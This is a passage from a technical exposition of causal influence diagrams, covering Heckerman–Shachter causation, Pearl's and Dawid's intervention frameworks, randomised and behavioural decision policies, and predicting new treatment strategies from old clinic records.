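Heckerman and Shachter define causation using the statistician Leonard Savage's concepts of acts, consequences and states of the world. The act and the state together determine the consequence. A state therefore specifies what would happen under every available act, and all uncertainty is about which state is the actual one.

For example, a doctor recommends for or against a drug, and the patient may or may not take it and may or may not recover. Each of the two recommendations has four possible consequences, which makes 4² = 16 conceivable states. In one of them, the patient takes the drug only if the doctor recommends it and recovers only after taking it. Heckerman and Shachter rule out the four states in which the recommendation changes whether the patient recovers without changing whether they take the drug, leaving twelve.

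Write X[s, d] for the value of X in state s under act d. The definitions are:

- **Unresponsive.** X is unresponsive to the decisions D if X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂] for every possible state s and every pair of acts d₁ and d₂.
- **Unresponsive in states limited by Y.** Whenever Y[s, d₁] = Y[s, d₂], it is also true that X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂]. In other words, the decisions cannot change X without changing Y.
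- **Cause with respect to D.** A set of variables C causes X if X is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no smaller part of C would do.

In the drug example, recovery responds to the recommendation, but only when the recommendation changes whether the patient takes the drug. So taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. In the sailor example, neither the storm nor the barometer reading responds to the decision to sail, so neither has a cause with respect to that decision, and the direction of the arrow between them doesn't matter. If the sailor can also squeeze the barometer, the reading responds to the squeezing but the storm does not, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

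A variable that is unresponsive to a decision is independent of it, but the coin bet shows that the converse is false. Limited unresponsiveness does not guarantee conditional independence, although Heckerman and Shachter said in their 1994 paper that it did. Suppose cautious patients follow advice and also recover more often. Among patients who took the drug, those advised against it will include fewer cautious people and have a lower recovery rate, even if the advice has no effect on recovery. A modeller therefore can't confirm a causal claim just by checking records for conditional independence.

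Because the definition refers to a set of decisions, the direction of causation can depend on what someone is able to do. Heckerman and Shachter describe gas in a cylinder with a movable lid. Putting weights on the lid sets the pressure, which determines the volume, whereas fixing the lid in place sets the volume, which determines the pressure. Nobody can do both at once, so no single diagram needs arrows in both directions.

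The available decisions also determine which variables count as causes. The patient's genes are not a cause with respect to the doctor's recommendation, because no recommendation can change them. They can become a cause if the doctor can also offer gene therapy. Shachter and Heckerman add that if the therapy has side effects on recovery, the causes of recovery are the therapy and the drug rather than the genes and the drug.

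In their 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter call an influence diagram causal if the decisions can change a variable only by changing at least one of its parents. It follows that the decisions cannot affect a variable if no path runs to it from any decision. Both barometer diagrams qualify, since sailing affects neither the storm nor the reading. A stricter definition requires the diagram to become a causal Bayesian network however its decision nodes are filled. Only the first diagram meets this definition, because the diagram must also correctly predict the effects of interventions on the barometer.

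The two definitions coincide if the diagram is detailed enough. Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a causal diagram has no superfluous arrows, and has a decision to set each chance variable that has children, then every variable's parents are its causes.

### Clean interventions

A decision is a direct intervention on X if it can change X and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. An atomic intervention, the action that do(X = x) represents, is a direct intervention on one variable. Its options are to set that variable to any one of its values or to do nothing ("idle").

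The modeller can test whether a real action qualifies by looking for a case where the action leaves X unchanged but changes something else. In Heckerman and Shachter's stolen-money example, this would happen if the recipient already felt wealthy but the gift upset them.

The size of an action can matter too. A doctor who pays patients a small sum to take a drug probably affects their recovery only through the drug. Patients paid a large sum might also buy better care, so even those who would have taken the drug anyway could recover more often. In Shachter and Heckerman's example, a software upgrade is meant to improve a system by fixing its bugs. If it also introduces new bugs, it is not a direct intervention on the old ones.

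A modeller can still evaluate a strategy that has such side effects by drawing an extra arrow from the decision to whatever else it affects. But side effects are a problem when someone uses do(X = x) in a causal network to predict the effects of a real action that does more than set X.

Heckerman and Shachter also define canonical form, a more detailed kind of diagram. Every chance variable that responds to a decision must be a descendant of a decision, and every chance descendant of a decision must be a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty moves into "mapping variables", which do not respond to the decisions and specify how one variable would react to others. In the clinic, a mild patient's mapping variable has four values, because the patient might recover only if treated, only if untreated, in both cases or in neither.

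A diagram in canonical form needs more probabilities than an ordinary one. The recovery rates of 90 and 80 percent imply that between 10 and 20 percent of mild patients would recover only if treated, but don't determine the exact share. Analysts need canonical form for counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it, but not for choosing a strategy.

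### Whether to list the actions

Pearl complained in 1994 that influence diagrams represent each action as a node, so the modeller has to anticipate every relevant action. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit would need a node for every component they could replace and every connection they could make to a voltage source. A causal network contains the effects of these actions implicitly. If a circuit has ten components with two states each, and an engineer can leave each one alone or fix it in either state, a causal network covers all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of interventions with ten tables.

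The following year, Heckerman and Shachter criticised Pearl's framework for taking atomic interventions as given, since recognising one already requires causal knowledge. They also proved that Pearl's structural equations, which describe each variable as a function of its parents and a random disturbance, are a special case of canonical form. In this case, each variable has its own atomic intervention, and the disturbances are mapping variables.

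Pearl is right that a causal network is more compact, but this compactness depends on an assumption about every variable. An engineer often has good reason to think that replacing one part of a circuit board leaves the others working as before. The same assumption is much harder to defend for a person's wealth. If the modeller needs to evaluate only a few actions, it may be easier to list them and check each one.

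### Drawing an intervention as a decision

Conversely, an analyst can turn an intervention on a causal network into a choice at a decision node by giving the variable X a regime indicator, F, as an extra parent. If F is idle, X keeps its usual table. If F is do(x), X equals x with probability 1, whatever the values of its other parents. The effect of the intervention is then the distribution given F = do(x).

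In the clinic, the settings of F could be idle (the doctor's old habit), do(D = 0), do(D = 1), the fair coin and the 25/75 rule. Choosing one of them is a decision, so F behaves like a decision node whose options are mechanisms. Pearl gives F an arbitrary probability distribution, which has no effect because every calculation conditions on F. Dawid gives F no distribution, draws it as a square and calls the result an augmented graph.

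Dawid uses such graphs to state when an analyst can carry results from one regime to another. In the simplest case, the outcome Y is independent of F given the treatment T, so people who received a given treatment have the same distribution of outcomes whether it arose naturally or was imposed. This independence is meaningful even though F is not random, because it only compares distributions across the settings of F. In practice, the analyst can check it by comparing the outcome rates for each treatment under different regimes.

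The clinic fails this test if the analyst ignores severity:

| Setting of F | Recovery among treated | Recovery among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| do(D = 0) | No such patients | 0.56 |
| do(D = 1) | 0.78 | No such patients |
| Fair coin | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| The 25/75 rule | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The failure occurs because treatment D is a collider on the path F → D ← S → Y, so conditioning on D connects F to recovery. Conditioning on severity S as well blocks the path. Among treated patients, the recovery rate is then 0.9 for mild illness and 0.6 for severe illness, under every regime that treats any patients with that severity. The share of severe cases is also 40 percent in every regime. An analyst needs these two facts to predict the recovery rate under a new rule.

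The same comparison shows that the causal barometer diagram is the one with an arrow from storm to reading. We add an indicator F that can force the reading. The graph F → reading ← storm implies that the storm is independent of F, which is correct because the probability of a storm is 0.3 in every regime. The graph F → reading → storm implies that the storm is independent of F given the reading. This is false because the probability of a storm is 0.66 after a natural low reading and 0.3 after a forced low one.

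Pearl and Dawid have argued about where such a graph should come from. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, compares Dawid's framework with causal graphs and finds the two compatible in many respects. According to Dawid's response, Pearl objected that two graphs can fit the same observations but have different causal implications once an indicator is attached, as the barometer diagrams do. Dawid agrees, but denies starting from a purely observational graph. Dawid thinks that the modeller should include the indicators from the start, and that Pearl's causal graphs already have an indicator on every variable, though Pearl does not draw them.

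Pearl also objected that a modeller has to check Dawid's assumptions by judgement for every decision variable. Dawid replied that the same assumptions are implicit in Pearl's graphs and need the same checking.

Drawing the indicators explicitly lets the modeller leave out interventions that are irrelevant or impossible. A fall in air pressure both lowers the reading and helps to bring on the storm. Interpreted as a causal network, the graph storm → reading implies that dispersing the storm would cut the chance of a low reading to 0.2, when it should stay at 0.41. An augmented graph with an indicator only on the reading does not imply this. In Dawid's graphs, the arrows have no causal meaning beyond the independences that involve an indicator, so the arrow from the storm to the reading could represent a shared cause.

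### When the regimes agree by accident

In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) argue that the outcome can pass Dawid's test for the wrong reasons. In their example, a manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol. It hires a company to run a randomised trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company alters the measuring software so that the trial's results match the earlier finding.

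Suppose the supplement does nothing, and that half the population exercises and takes it. Of these people, 20 percent have high cholesterol, compared with 60 percent of the rest. With unaltered software, a trial would find 40 percent in both groups. The altered software reports 20 percent among those assigned the supplement and 60 percent among the others, as in the earlier study. The rate for each treatment is then the same in both regimes, so the outcome is independent of F given the treatment.

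Richardson and Robins would detect the problem with an intention-to-treat variable, which records the treatment each person would have received without any intervention. Suppose the software hides half the high readings in the supplement group. Within that group, it reports high cholesterol for 10 percent of people who would have taken the supplement anyway and 30 percent of those who would not. If takers and non-takers differed only in their treatment, the two percentages would be the same.

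Dawid's 2020 paper uses intention-to-treat variables to justify the independence assumptions but leaves these variables out of the final graph. Richardson and Robins would keep them and drop the treatment actually received. The received treatment is a deterministic function of the intention and the regime, and d-separation can miss independences in graphs with deterministic relationships. With this change, Dawid's theory becomes equivalent to theirs, which uses potential outcomes, a separate outcome variable for each treatment a person might receive.

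Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, rejects the need for intentions. The settings of F stand for specific interventions that the modeller has described. If they stand for entering this company's trial, including its altered software, the graph correctly predicts the trial's reported results. Dawid also describes uses of the test that don't involve intentions, such as checking that a medical device has the same error rates in every hospital.

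Dawid's answer is consistent, but it makes the description of each setting of F crucial. Someone deciding whether to buy the supplement wants to know the effect of taking it at home, which is a different intervention from entering the trial. A modeller should therefore write down what each setting involves, including how the outcome is measured. If researchers can ask participants about their intentions before assigning treatments, the answers provide a further check.

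Dawid did concede a second criticism, about strategies with several decisions. Some of the 2020 proofs showed that changing one indicator at a time made no difference, and concluded that changing several together made none either. Richardson and Robins showed that this inference can fail if the settings are available only in certain combinations. Their example is treatments whose second stage completes the first, such as removing the stitches from a particular operation.

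For example, suppose a hospital offers two versions of operation A, each with a choice of two follow-ups designed for A, and likewise for operation B. Changing one stage at a time never leads from A to B, so these comparisons could all show no difference even if patients do much better after B. The inference is valid if the modeller can vary each setting freely. Richardson and Robins prove that it is also valid under the weaker condition that at least one imposed stage can be returned to idle from any combination of settings.

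### A checklist for arrows

The modeller can check an influence diagram one arrow at a time, including the arrows that are missing:

| Arrow | What the modeller must believe | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Into a decision | The agent will know the variable's value when choosing, and the choice can't change that value. | The agent can't carry out the recommended strategy. Without the reading, the sailor's best value falls from 50 to 10. |
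| From a decision to a chance node | The table gives the forecast for each option if the agent chooses it. | Outcome rates among people given the option change with the rule, as from 64 to 78 percent in the clinic. |
| Between chance nodes, where nobody will intervene | The joint distribution is right. The arrow can point either way. | Variables that should be independent according to the graph are dependent in the data. |
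| From X to Y, where someone may set X | Given its parents, Y has the same distribution whether X arose naturally or someone set it. | Setting X does not change Y as predicted, as with the forced barometer. |
| No arrow from a decision to Y | The decision can change Y only by changing Y's parents. | Y changes even when its parents don't, as when a gift of stolen money upsets someone already wealthy. |
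| From a regime indicator to X | Each setting stands for a specific action, and no other variable's table depends on the setting. | A trial and the later rollout give different results, although both set X to the same value. |
| Into a utility node | The score depends on nothing else. | The decision maker prefers one of two outcomes that have the same score. |

The two barometer diagrams would fit the sailor's logbook equally well, however many voyages it covered. To choose between them, the modeller needs entries from voyages on which someone deliberately changed the barometer's reading, or some knowledge of how barometers work.

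## Choosing the form of randomisation

After checking the arrows in the diagram, a modeller still has to choose what kind of rule to use at the decision node. For a single agent who remembers all its earlier decisions and observations, some pure rule is always at least as good as any randomised one. Randomising becomes useful when the agent faces an opponent, has to meet a quota, forgets something it knew earlier, or can learn from an experiment.

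### Four forms of rule

An intervention on D replaces D's factor in the product. The forms below differ in what the new factor can depend on. Here o is the agent's observations and n is the natural value of D, the value D would have taken without the intervention.

| Form | New factor for D | Arrows into D | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 if d = c, otherwise 0 | None | Treat everyone |
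| Function of observations | 1 if d = g(o), otherwise 0 | From the observations used | Give Covid patients steroids for six days once their blood oxygen falls |
| Random given observations | A distribution π over d for each o | From the observations used | Ration a scarce drug by lottery, with better odds for severe cases |
| Random given the natural value | A distribution q over d for each n and o | From the natural value and the observations used | Make half of all current smokers quit |

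The steroid and smoking examples come from Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*. They call a constant rule "static", a function of observations "dynamic", and any rule that uses the natural value a "modified treatment policy". Correa and Bareinboim use "atomic" and "conditional" for the first two. *Efficient estimation of modified treatment policy effects* (2022) describes the taxonomy of stochastic interventions as unsettled, so checking a rule's inputs is safer than relying on its name.

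For a single agent, giving a rule more inputs can't lower the best achievable value, because the rule can ignore them. *Probabilistic Structural Controllability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos, 2015) ranks interventions by the inputs they can use, from those that depend on nothing to those that can use all of a variable's ancestors. In an example with the same structure as one in the paper, a thermostat heats a house on cold days and switches off on warm ones, so the residents are always comfortable. If half of all days are warm, forcing the heating to stay on, or to stay off, makes the residents comfortable only half the time. A rule that responds to the weather keeps them comfortable every day.

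Tossing a coin for the heating each morning also keeps the residents comfortable on only half of the days, even though the heating is on as often as it was under the thermostat. Someone who can't see the weather but can see what the thermostat is about to do can keep the residents comfortable by leaving it alone. The natural value is useful because it depends on the weather, which this person can't observe.

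### Rules that need an existing mechanism

The decision rule at a decision node D can be a constant, a function of observations or a distribution given observations. For a rule to use the natural value, which is what the agent would otherwise have done, the diagram must contain that value, and a blank decision node has none. The modeller therefore adds a chance node N for the natural value, fills its table from existing behaviour, and draws an information link from N to D. The arrows that previously went into D now go into N. N plays the same role as the intention-to-treat variable in Dawid's framework.

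Suppose the clinic lets the doctor make a provisional decision by habit, then tosses a coin and cancels half of the planned treatments. The joint distribution is

P(s, n, d, y) = P(s) × P(n | s) × q(d | n, s) × P(y | s, d)

with q(1 | n, s) equal to 0.5 if n = 1 and 0 if n = 0. Summing over n leaves an ordinary randomised rule that treats 5 percent of mild patients and 45 percent of severe ones, and 63.5 percent of all patients recover.

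The clinic could get the same recovery rate by ignoring the doctor's provisional decision and drawing lots at 5 and 45 percent. This works because the last factor, P(y | s, d), does not contain n. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (2022) requires that the natural value, here the provisional decision, affects the outcome only through the treatment actually received. The provisional decision and the outcome must also share no unrecorded cause. If the doctor's habit reflects a hunch about frailty, cancelling half of the planned treatments will leave a different group of patients treated than drawing lots would. The thermostat is an extreme case, since its setting depends entirely on the unseen weather.

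*Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) draws the same distinction for policies that act on an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, a clinic might send reminder letters to a random half of its patients. The letters change how many patients take the treatment, but the patients who respond are not a random sample, so sending letters is not equivalent to assigning treatment by a lottery that produces the same treatment rate.

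To model a policy such as the 90 percent cut in under-21 smoking, we need the old probabilities but not each person's natural value. *Incremental Propensity Score Interventions*, a primer for researchers who study the effects of drugs, recommends shifting the probability of treatment to model changes in guidelines or reimbursement. Suppose a new guideline doubles the odds that the doctor treats each patient. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9 for mild patients, a probability of 18.2 percent, and from 9:1 to 18:1 for severe patients, a probability of 94.7 percent. The recovery rate rises from 71 to 72.2 percent. The new probabilities form an ordinary decision rule.

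Natural values are harder to define when there are several decisions. Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values*, define the natural value at each step as the treatment a patient would receive if the policy had applied at all earlier steps and then stopped. Their simplest example delays a vaccine booster by one period. Nobody gets it in the first period, and in the second it goes to those who would have had it in the first. A rule that sees only the current natural value and the treatments actually given can't identify these people, because nobody received a booster in the first period. The graph therefore needs an extra arrow from the first natural value to the second decision.

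Another of their policies substitutes non-invasive support the first time doctors would start invasive ventilation, and then lets the doctors decide. Suppose a patient's records show non-invasive support followed by two periods of invasive ventilation. Under the policy, the patient would get non-invasive support in the first two periods. The records don't show what would happen in the third, because the substitution may change the patient's condition and therefore what the doctors would do next.

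### Why one agent rarely needs a coin

In the formula for expected utility, each term contains the factor π(d | o) exactly once. Collecting the terms that share the same o and d gives

EU(π) = the sum, over all o and d, of π(d | o) × W(o, d)

where W(o, d) is the sum, over all other variables, of the remaining factors multiplied by the utility. W does not depend on π, so expected utility is linear in the decision rule. For each observation o, the rule takes a weighted average of the values W(o, d), and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Choosing the option with the largest W(o, d) for each o is therefore at least as good as any randomised rule.

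In the clinic with a penalty of 0.2 per treatment, W is 0.42 for treating mild patients and 0.48 for not treating them. For severe patients, it is 0.16 with treatment and 0.08 without. If the doctor treats a share m of mild patients and a share v of severe ones, then

EU(π) = 0.56 − 0.06m + 0.08v

The best choice is m = 0 and v = 1, which gives 0.64. The 25/75 rule gives 0.605, as before. A randomised rule can equal the best pure rule only by mixing options that tie for best.

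With several decisions, the modeller can apply the same argument to one rule at a time, holding the others fixed. Replacing every rule this way never lowers expected utility and produces a pure policy. An agent that forgets nothing therefore never needs to randomise, as long as nobody else responds to its policy.

The argument requires only that each decision has a separate rule, so it also covers many agents with poor memories. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) distinguish forgetful agents, which don't remember what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded ones, which don't know whether they have already made a decision. They prove that if the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent that is not absent-minded has a pure policy at least as good as any randomised one.

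### When a coin helps

Fox and colleagues illustrate absent-mindedness with a well-known problem about a driver on a motorway with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so the same rule has to apply at each. If the driver exits with probability p, the expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

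The driver's expected payoff is 0 from always exiting, 1 from never exiting, and 4/3 from exiting with probability 1/3 at each junction. The proof of linearity fails because the same rule appears twice in the product, giving a squared term. In a graph with mechanism variables, one decision-rule node has arrows to both decisions, and each arrow represents an independent draw. Tossing a single coin before setting out would not help, because it would commit the driver to either always exiting or never exiting, and no mixture of 0 and 1 exceeds 1.

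A constraint can also make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the clinic has enough of the drug for only 30 percent of patients, and there is no penalty for treatment. The recovery rate is 0.56 + 0.06m + 0.16v, and the treated share, 0.6m + 0.4v, can't exceed 0.3. Severe patients make up 40 percent of the total and mild patients 60 percent, so the only pure rule within the limit is to treat nobody. A lottery that treats three quarters of severe patients raises the recovery rate from 56 to 68 percent. If the doctor could predict which severe patients would benefit most, a pure rule choosing them would be better still.

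The proof of linearity implies that an experimenter whose model included every relevant cause could learn as much by assigning treatments from a fixed list as by randomising. But a fixed list might be correlated with a cause missing from the model. For instance, if the clinic treated all morning patients and no afternoon patients, and sicker people came in early, the comparison would be misleading. Assigning treatments by coin toss prevents any systematic link between treatment and such causes, including those nobody has thought of.

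The remaining reason to randomise is that an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. The agent may then also need to coordinate its random choices.

### One coin or two

A behavioural policy randomises separately at each decision. All the randomised policies so far have been behavioural, except for the driver's single coin. A mixed policy randomises once, before the first decision, by drawing a complete pure plan that the agent then follows.

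Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice and can't remember the first choice when making the second. An opponent guesses heads or tails without seeing either choice. The agent wins if its two choices match each other and differ from the guess. Fox and colleagues describe a similar game, in which a player submits a move in advance, forgets it, and forfeits if they confirm a different move on the day.

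| Agent's choices | Two fair coins | One shared fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With one shared coin, the agent's choices always match, and they differ from the opponent's guess half the time. The agent therefore wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the agent flips independent coins at the two choices, with probabilities p and q of heads. The agent wins with probability pq if the opponent guesses tails and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the opponent guesses heads. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. They therefore can't both exceed 1/4, so the most the agent can guarantee is a 1/4 chance of winning, which two fair coins achieve.

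This game therefore has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, where an equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Against any fixed way of guessing, the agent can win at least half the time by making the less-guessed choice both times. But if the agent tosses a separate coin for each choice, the opponent can keep the agent's chance of winning to at most 1/4, however the coins are biased. Hammond and colleagues prove the same result for a version with a penalty for mismatched choices. If both players can use mixed policies, there is an equilibrium in which each tosses one fair coin.

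In the diagram, the agent's choices B₁ and B₂ have no arrow between them and no shared parent. Whatever rules the agent adopts, the product contains π(b₁) × π(b₂), so the choices are independent. Two stochastic interventions can give each choice a 50 percent chance of heads, but they can't make the choices match every time. To represent the shared coin, the modeller has to add a node C with arrows to both choices:

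P(c, b₁, b₂) = π(c) × π(b₁ | c) × π(b₂ | c)

C and the two decisions form a fork, in which each decision copies the value of C. With C added to the graph, the mixed policy is again a set of ordinary decision rules, one for each of the three nodes. Fox and colleagues draw C as a decision node because the agent chooses its distribution.

The new arrows are information links, so the modeller should check that the agent can use them. An agent that forgets everything before the second choice will also forget the coin unless it has written the result down. The opponent must not see the coin, because an opponent who copied C would win every time.

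The agent could remember its first choice instead of adding a coin. With an arrow from B₁ to B₂, it could choose at random at B₁ and repeat that choice at B₂, which also guarantees 1/2. An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows all its earlier choices and everything it observed when making them. Hammond and colleagues prove that an agent with perfect recall can match any mixed policy with a behavioural one that gives the same joint distribution. In the proof, each later decision rule assigns each move its conditional probability under the mixed policy, given what the agent remembers.

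A weaker condition, sufficient recall, guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies if every agent meets it. To check it, the modeller draws an arrow from one of an agent's decision rules to another whenever changing the first could change which version of the second is best. The agent has sufficient recall if these arrows form no loop. They form a loop in the two-choice game because the best rule for each choice depends on the rule for the other. A shopkeeper who sets the price of umbrellas, forgets it, and then sets the price of sunscreen has sufficient recall if the two products' profits are unrelated. Using a shared coin to correlate the prices wouldn't raise the expected profit.

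Behavioural policies are also much easier to write down. For one yes-or-no decision with three yes-or-no observations, a behavioural policy needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination of observations. There are 2⁸ = 256 pure rules, so a mixed policy needs 255 independent probabilities. It therefore makes sense to start with behavioural policies and add a shared coin only where the agent benefits from coordinating its choices and can do so.

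### What a probability leaves open

A decision rule determines how often the agent chooses each option, but not what the agent would have done in a particular case if its observations had been different. If the doctor treats half of the mild patients and half of the severe ones, the rule doesn't determine whether a particular mild patient who was treated would also have been treated if the illness had been severe.

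The probability that a patient would have received the same treatment decision at the other level of severity depends on how the doctor randomises. It is 1 if the doctor tosses one coin per patient and treats on heads whatever the severity. It is 1/2 if the doctor tosses two coins, one for mild illness and one for severe illness. It is 0 if the doctor tosses one coin but treats mild patients on heads and severe patients on tails. All three methods give the same joint distribution and the same expected utility. The clinic's records of severity, treatment and recovery can't show which method the doctor used, because each patient has only one level of severity.

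Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic mechanisms can usually produce the same decision rule. To answer counterfactual questions, the modeller has to decide which part of the randomness stays the same in the imagined situation. When nothing is known about the mechanism, they propose treating the agent's random choices as independent in two respects:

- **Across observations.** The agent makes a separate draw for each thing it might observe. In the example, this corresponds to using two coins, so the answer is 1/2.
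- **Across decision rules.** What the agent chose under one rule is not evidence about what it would have chosen under another.

This convention fits a behavioural policy, in which the agent randomises when it reaches a decision. But it can give strange answers when two rules are nearly identical. Suppose the doctor treats 25 percent of mild patients and considers raising this to 26 percent. For a mild patient who was treated under the old rule, the convention gives only a 26 percent chance of treatment under the new one. If the doctor instead draws a number between 0 and 1 for each patient and treats those below a cut-off, everyone treated with a cut-off of 0.25 would still be treated if it were raised to 0.26.

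De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, make a related point about counterfactuals that change a case's background conditions but not its mechanisms. Data can show how common different backgrounds are, but they don't generally determine which alternative background belongs with which actual one. De Aguas and Jullum treat this pairing as a modelling choice, and recommend testing how sensitive the answer is to the pairing or calculating bounds.

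If the doctor follows the 25/75 rule and treats a patient with mild illness, the probability that the doctor would also have treated this patient had the illness been severe can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how the doctor randomises. The independence convention gives 0.75. The probability is 1 if the doctor draws a single random number and treats mild illness when it is below 0.25 and severe illness when it is below 0.75, since any number below 0.25 is also below 0.75. Anyone who may later have to explain individual decisions should therefore record how the random draws work, as well as the probabilities.

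## Predicting a new strategy's effects from old data

Suppose the clinic has followed the 25/75 rule for years, and its manager asks how patients would do if the doctor tossed a fair coin for each one instead. The clinic's records cover only the old rule, but they may be enough to answer the question without running an experiment.

### Reweighting the records

Under either rule, the joint distribution is P(s) × π(d | s) × P(y | s, d), and only the middle factor differs. Dividing the new distribution by the old one therefore cancels everything except a weight:

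w(s, d) = π_new(d | s) / π_old(d | s)

To predict the recovery rate under the new rule, the analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by its weight and takes the average. Mild patients receive treatment twice as often under the coin flip as under the old rule, so each treated mild patient in the records gets a weight of two.

| Patients | Share of all patients who are in this group and recover | Weight | Product |
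|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 0.135 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 0.27 |
| Mild, untreated | 0.360 | 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3 | 0.24 |
| Severe, treated | 0.180 | 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3 | 0.12 |
| Severe, untreated | 0.020 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.695 | | 0.67 |

The result, 67 percent, is the true recovery rate under a fair coin.

If the records omit severity, the analyst knows only that 70 percent of treated patients and 69.1 percent of untreated ones recovered. Weighting the two groups equally predicts a recovery rate of about 69.5 percent, which is 2.5 percentage points too high and wrongly suggests that switching to the coin would change nothing. More records without severity would not correct this error.

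The weights depend on severity only through the two rules' probabilities. If the clinic had stored the treatment probability the doctor used for each patient, the analyst could calculate the weights for the coin without knowing severity.

Instead of reweighting, the analyst can estimate the recovery table and put it into the mixture formula. This avoids relying on the old probabilities, which reweighting needs, but errors in the table can make the forecast wrong. Statisticians often combine the two methods by predicting each outcome from a model and then adding the weighted average of the model's errors. Suppose the model leaves out severity, so its forecast for the coin is again 0.695. The weighted errors average −0.025, so the corrected forecast is 0.67. With enough data, this estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right.

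### Which strategies the records can evaluate

A strategy's effect is identifiable if an analyst can compute it from the available data and the causal graph alone. In 1994, Pearl considered rules that choose X at random, with probabilities depending on an observation Z that X does not affect. An analyst can evaluate every such rule if and only if P(y | do(x), z), the effect of each option at each value of Z, is identifiable. These are the only effects that appear in the mixture formula, and whoever designs the rule already knows its probabilities.

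This condition is stricter than identifying the plain effect P(y | do(x)). Suppose a doctor prescribes drug A or drug B and has always ignored a certain test. In the records, the four combinations of drug and test result are equally common. Patients recovered if they took A and tested positive, or took B and tested negative, and nobody else did. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The test detects which drug suits the patient. Prescribing by the test would cure everyone.
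- The drugs do nothing, and the half of patients who carry a certain gene recover anyway. The doctor gave A to smokers and B to non-smokers. The test is positive for smokers with the gene and for non-smokers without it. Prescribing by the test would cure half the patients.

Under both explanations, giving everyone A would cure half the patients, and so would giving everyone B. The records therefore determine the overall effect of each drug, but not the effect of choosing the drug by the test result. In the graph, the test is a collider on the path drug ← smoking → test ← gene → recovery, so conditioning on the test opens the path.

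A hidden cause doesn't always prevent a prediction. In another of Pearl's examples, an unrecorded gene may affect both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene does not affect the tar. The analyst can then go from smoking to tar and from tar to cancer, adjusting the second step for smoking:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum, over all z, of P(z | x) × [the sum, over all x′, of P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)]

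Here X is smoking, Z is tar and Y is cancer. Suppose half the population smokes, and that 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have tar deposits. Cancer rates are 40 percent for smokers with tar, 30 percent for smokers without it, 20 percent for non-smokers with tar and 10 percent for non-smokers without it. In the records, 39 percent of smokers and 11 percent of non-smokers get cancer. According to the formula, the rate would be 29 percent if everyone smoked and 21 percent if nobody did. If a lottery over smoking does not depend on the gene, the analyst can predict its cancer rate by averaging these two rates, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

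### Three rules for changing strategies

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for working out the effects of hard interventions from a graph and records. Correa and Bareinboim generalised it to randomised and conditional strategies. They call the result σ-calculus, after the symbol σ for the regime indicator. For a decision D with two possible regimes, σ and σ′, the rules are:

1. **Adding or dropping an observation.** P(y | w, t; σ) = P(y | w; σ) if W d-separates Y from T in the graph under σ.
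2. **Changing regime when the decision is observed.** P(y | d, w; σ) = P(y | d, w; σ′) if W d-separates Y from D after the analyst deletes the arrows out of D. This must hold in the graphs under both σ and σ′.
3. **Changing regime when the decision is not observed.** P(y | w; σ) = P(y | w; σ′) if W d-separates Y from D after the analyst deletes the arrows into D, again in both graphs. If D is an ancestor of W, those arrows stay.

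Rule 2 applies when, once we know the choice and W, how someone made the choice gives no further information about the outcome Y. Rule 3 applies when changing how someone chooses makes no difference to Y given W. The rules also work for sets of decisions and when other interventions are in force.

To predict the effect of a new rule π from records made under π₀, the analyst of the clinic's data starts by splitting the patients by severity and treatment:

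P(y; π) = the sum, over all s and d, of P(y | s, d; π) × P(d | s; π) × P(s; π)

Without the arrow from D to Y, severity d-separates treatment from recovery, so by Rule 2 the first factor equals P(y | s, d; π₀). Without the arrow from S to D, severity and treatment are independent, so by Rule 3 the last factor equals P(s; π₀). The middle factor is π(d | s) by definition. This gives

P(y; π) = the sum, over all s and d, of P(y | s, d; π₀) × π(d | s) × P(s; π₀)

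This is the mixture formula with the recorded recovery rates as its last factor.

### Why both graphs matter

A new strategy can add arrows to the graph, so a separation that holds in the old graph may fail in the new one. Hard interventions avoid this problem because they only remove arrows. Suppose the clinic assigned treatment by a fair coin, its records omit severity, and the manager wants to predict recovery under the 25/75 rule. In the old graph, treatment has no parents, so deleting the arrow from D to Y separates treatment from recovery. An analyst who checked only this graph would average the old recovery rates for treated and untreated patients, weighted by the new rule's overall treatment rate. As shown earlier, this gives 0.659 instead of 0.695. The new graph contains the fork D ← S → Y, so under Rule 2 the analyst must condition on severity, even though the coin flip did not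 depend on it.

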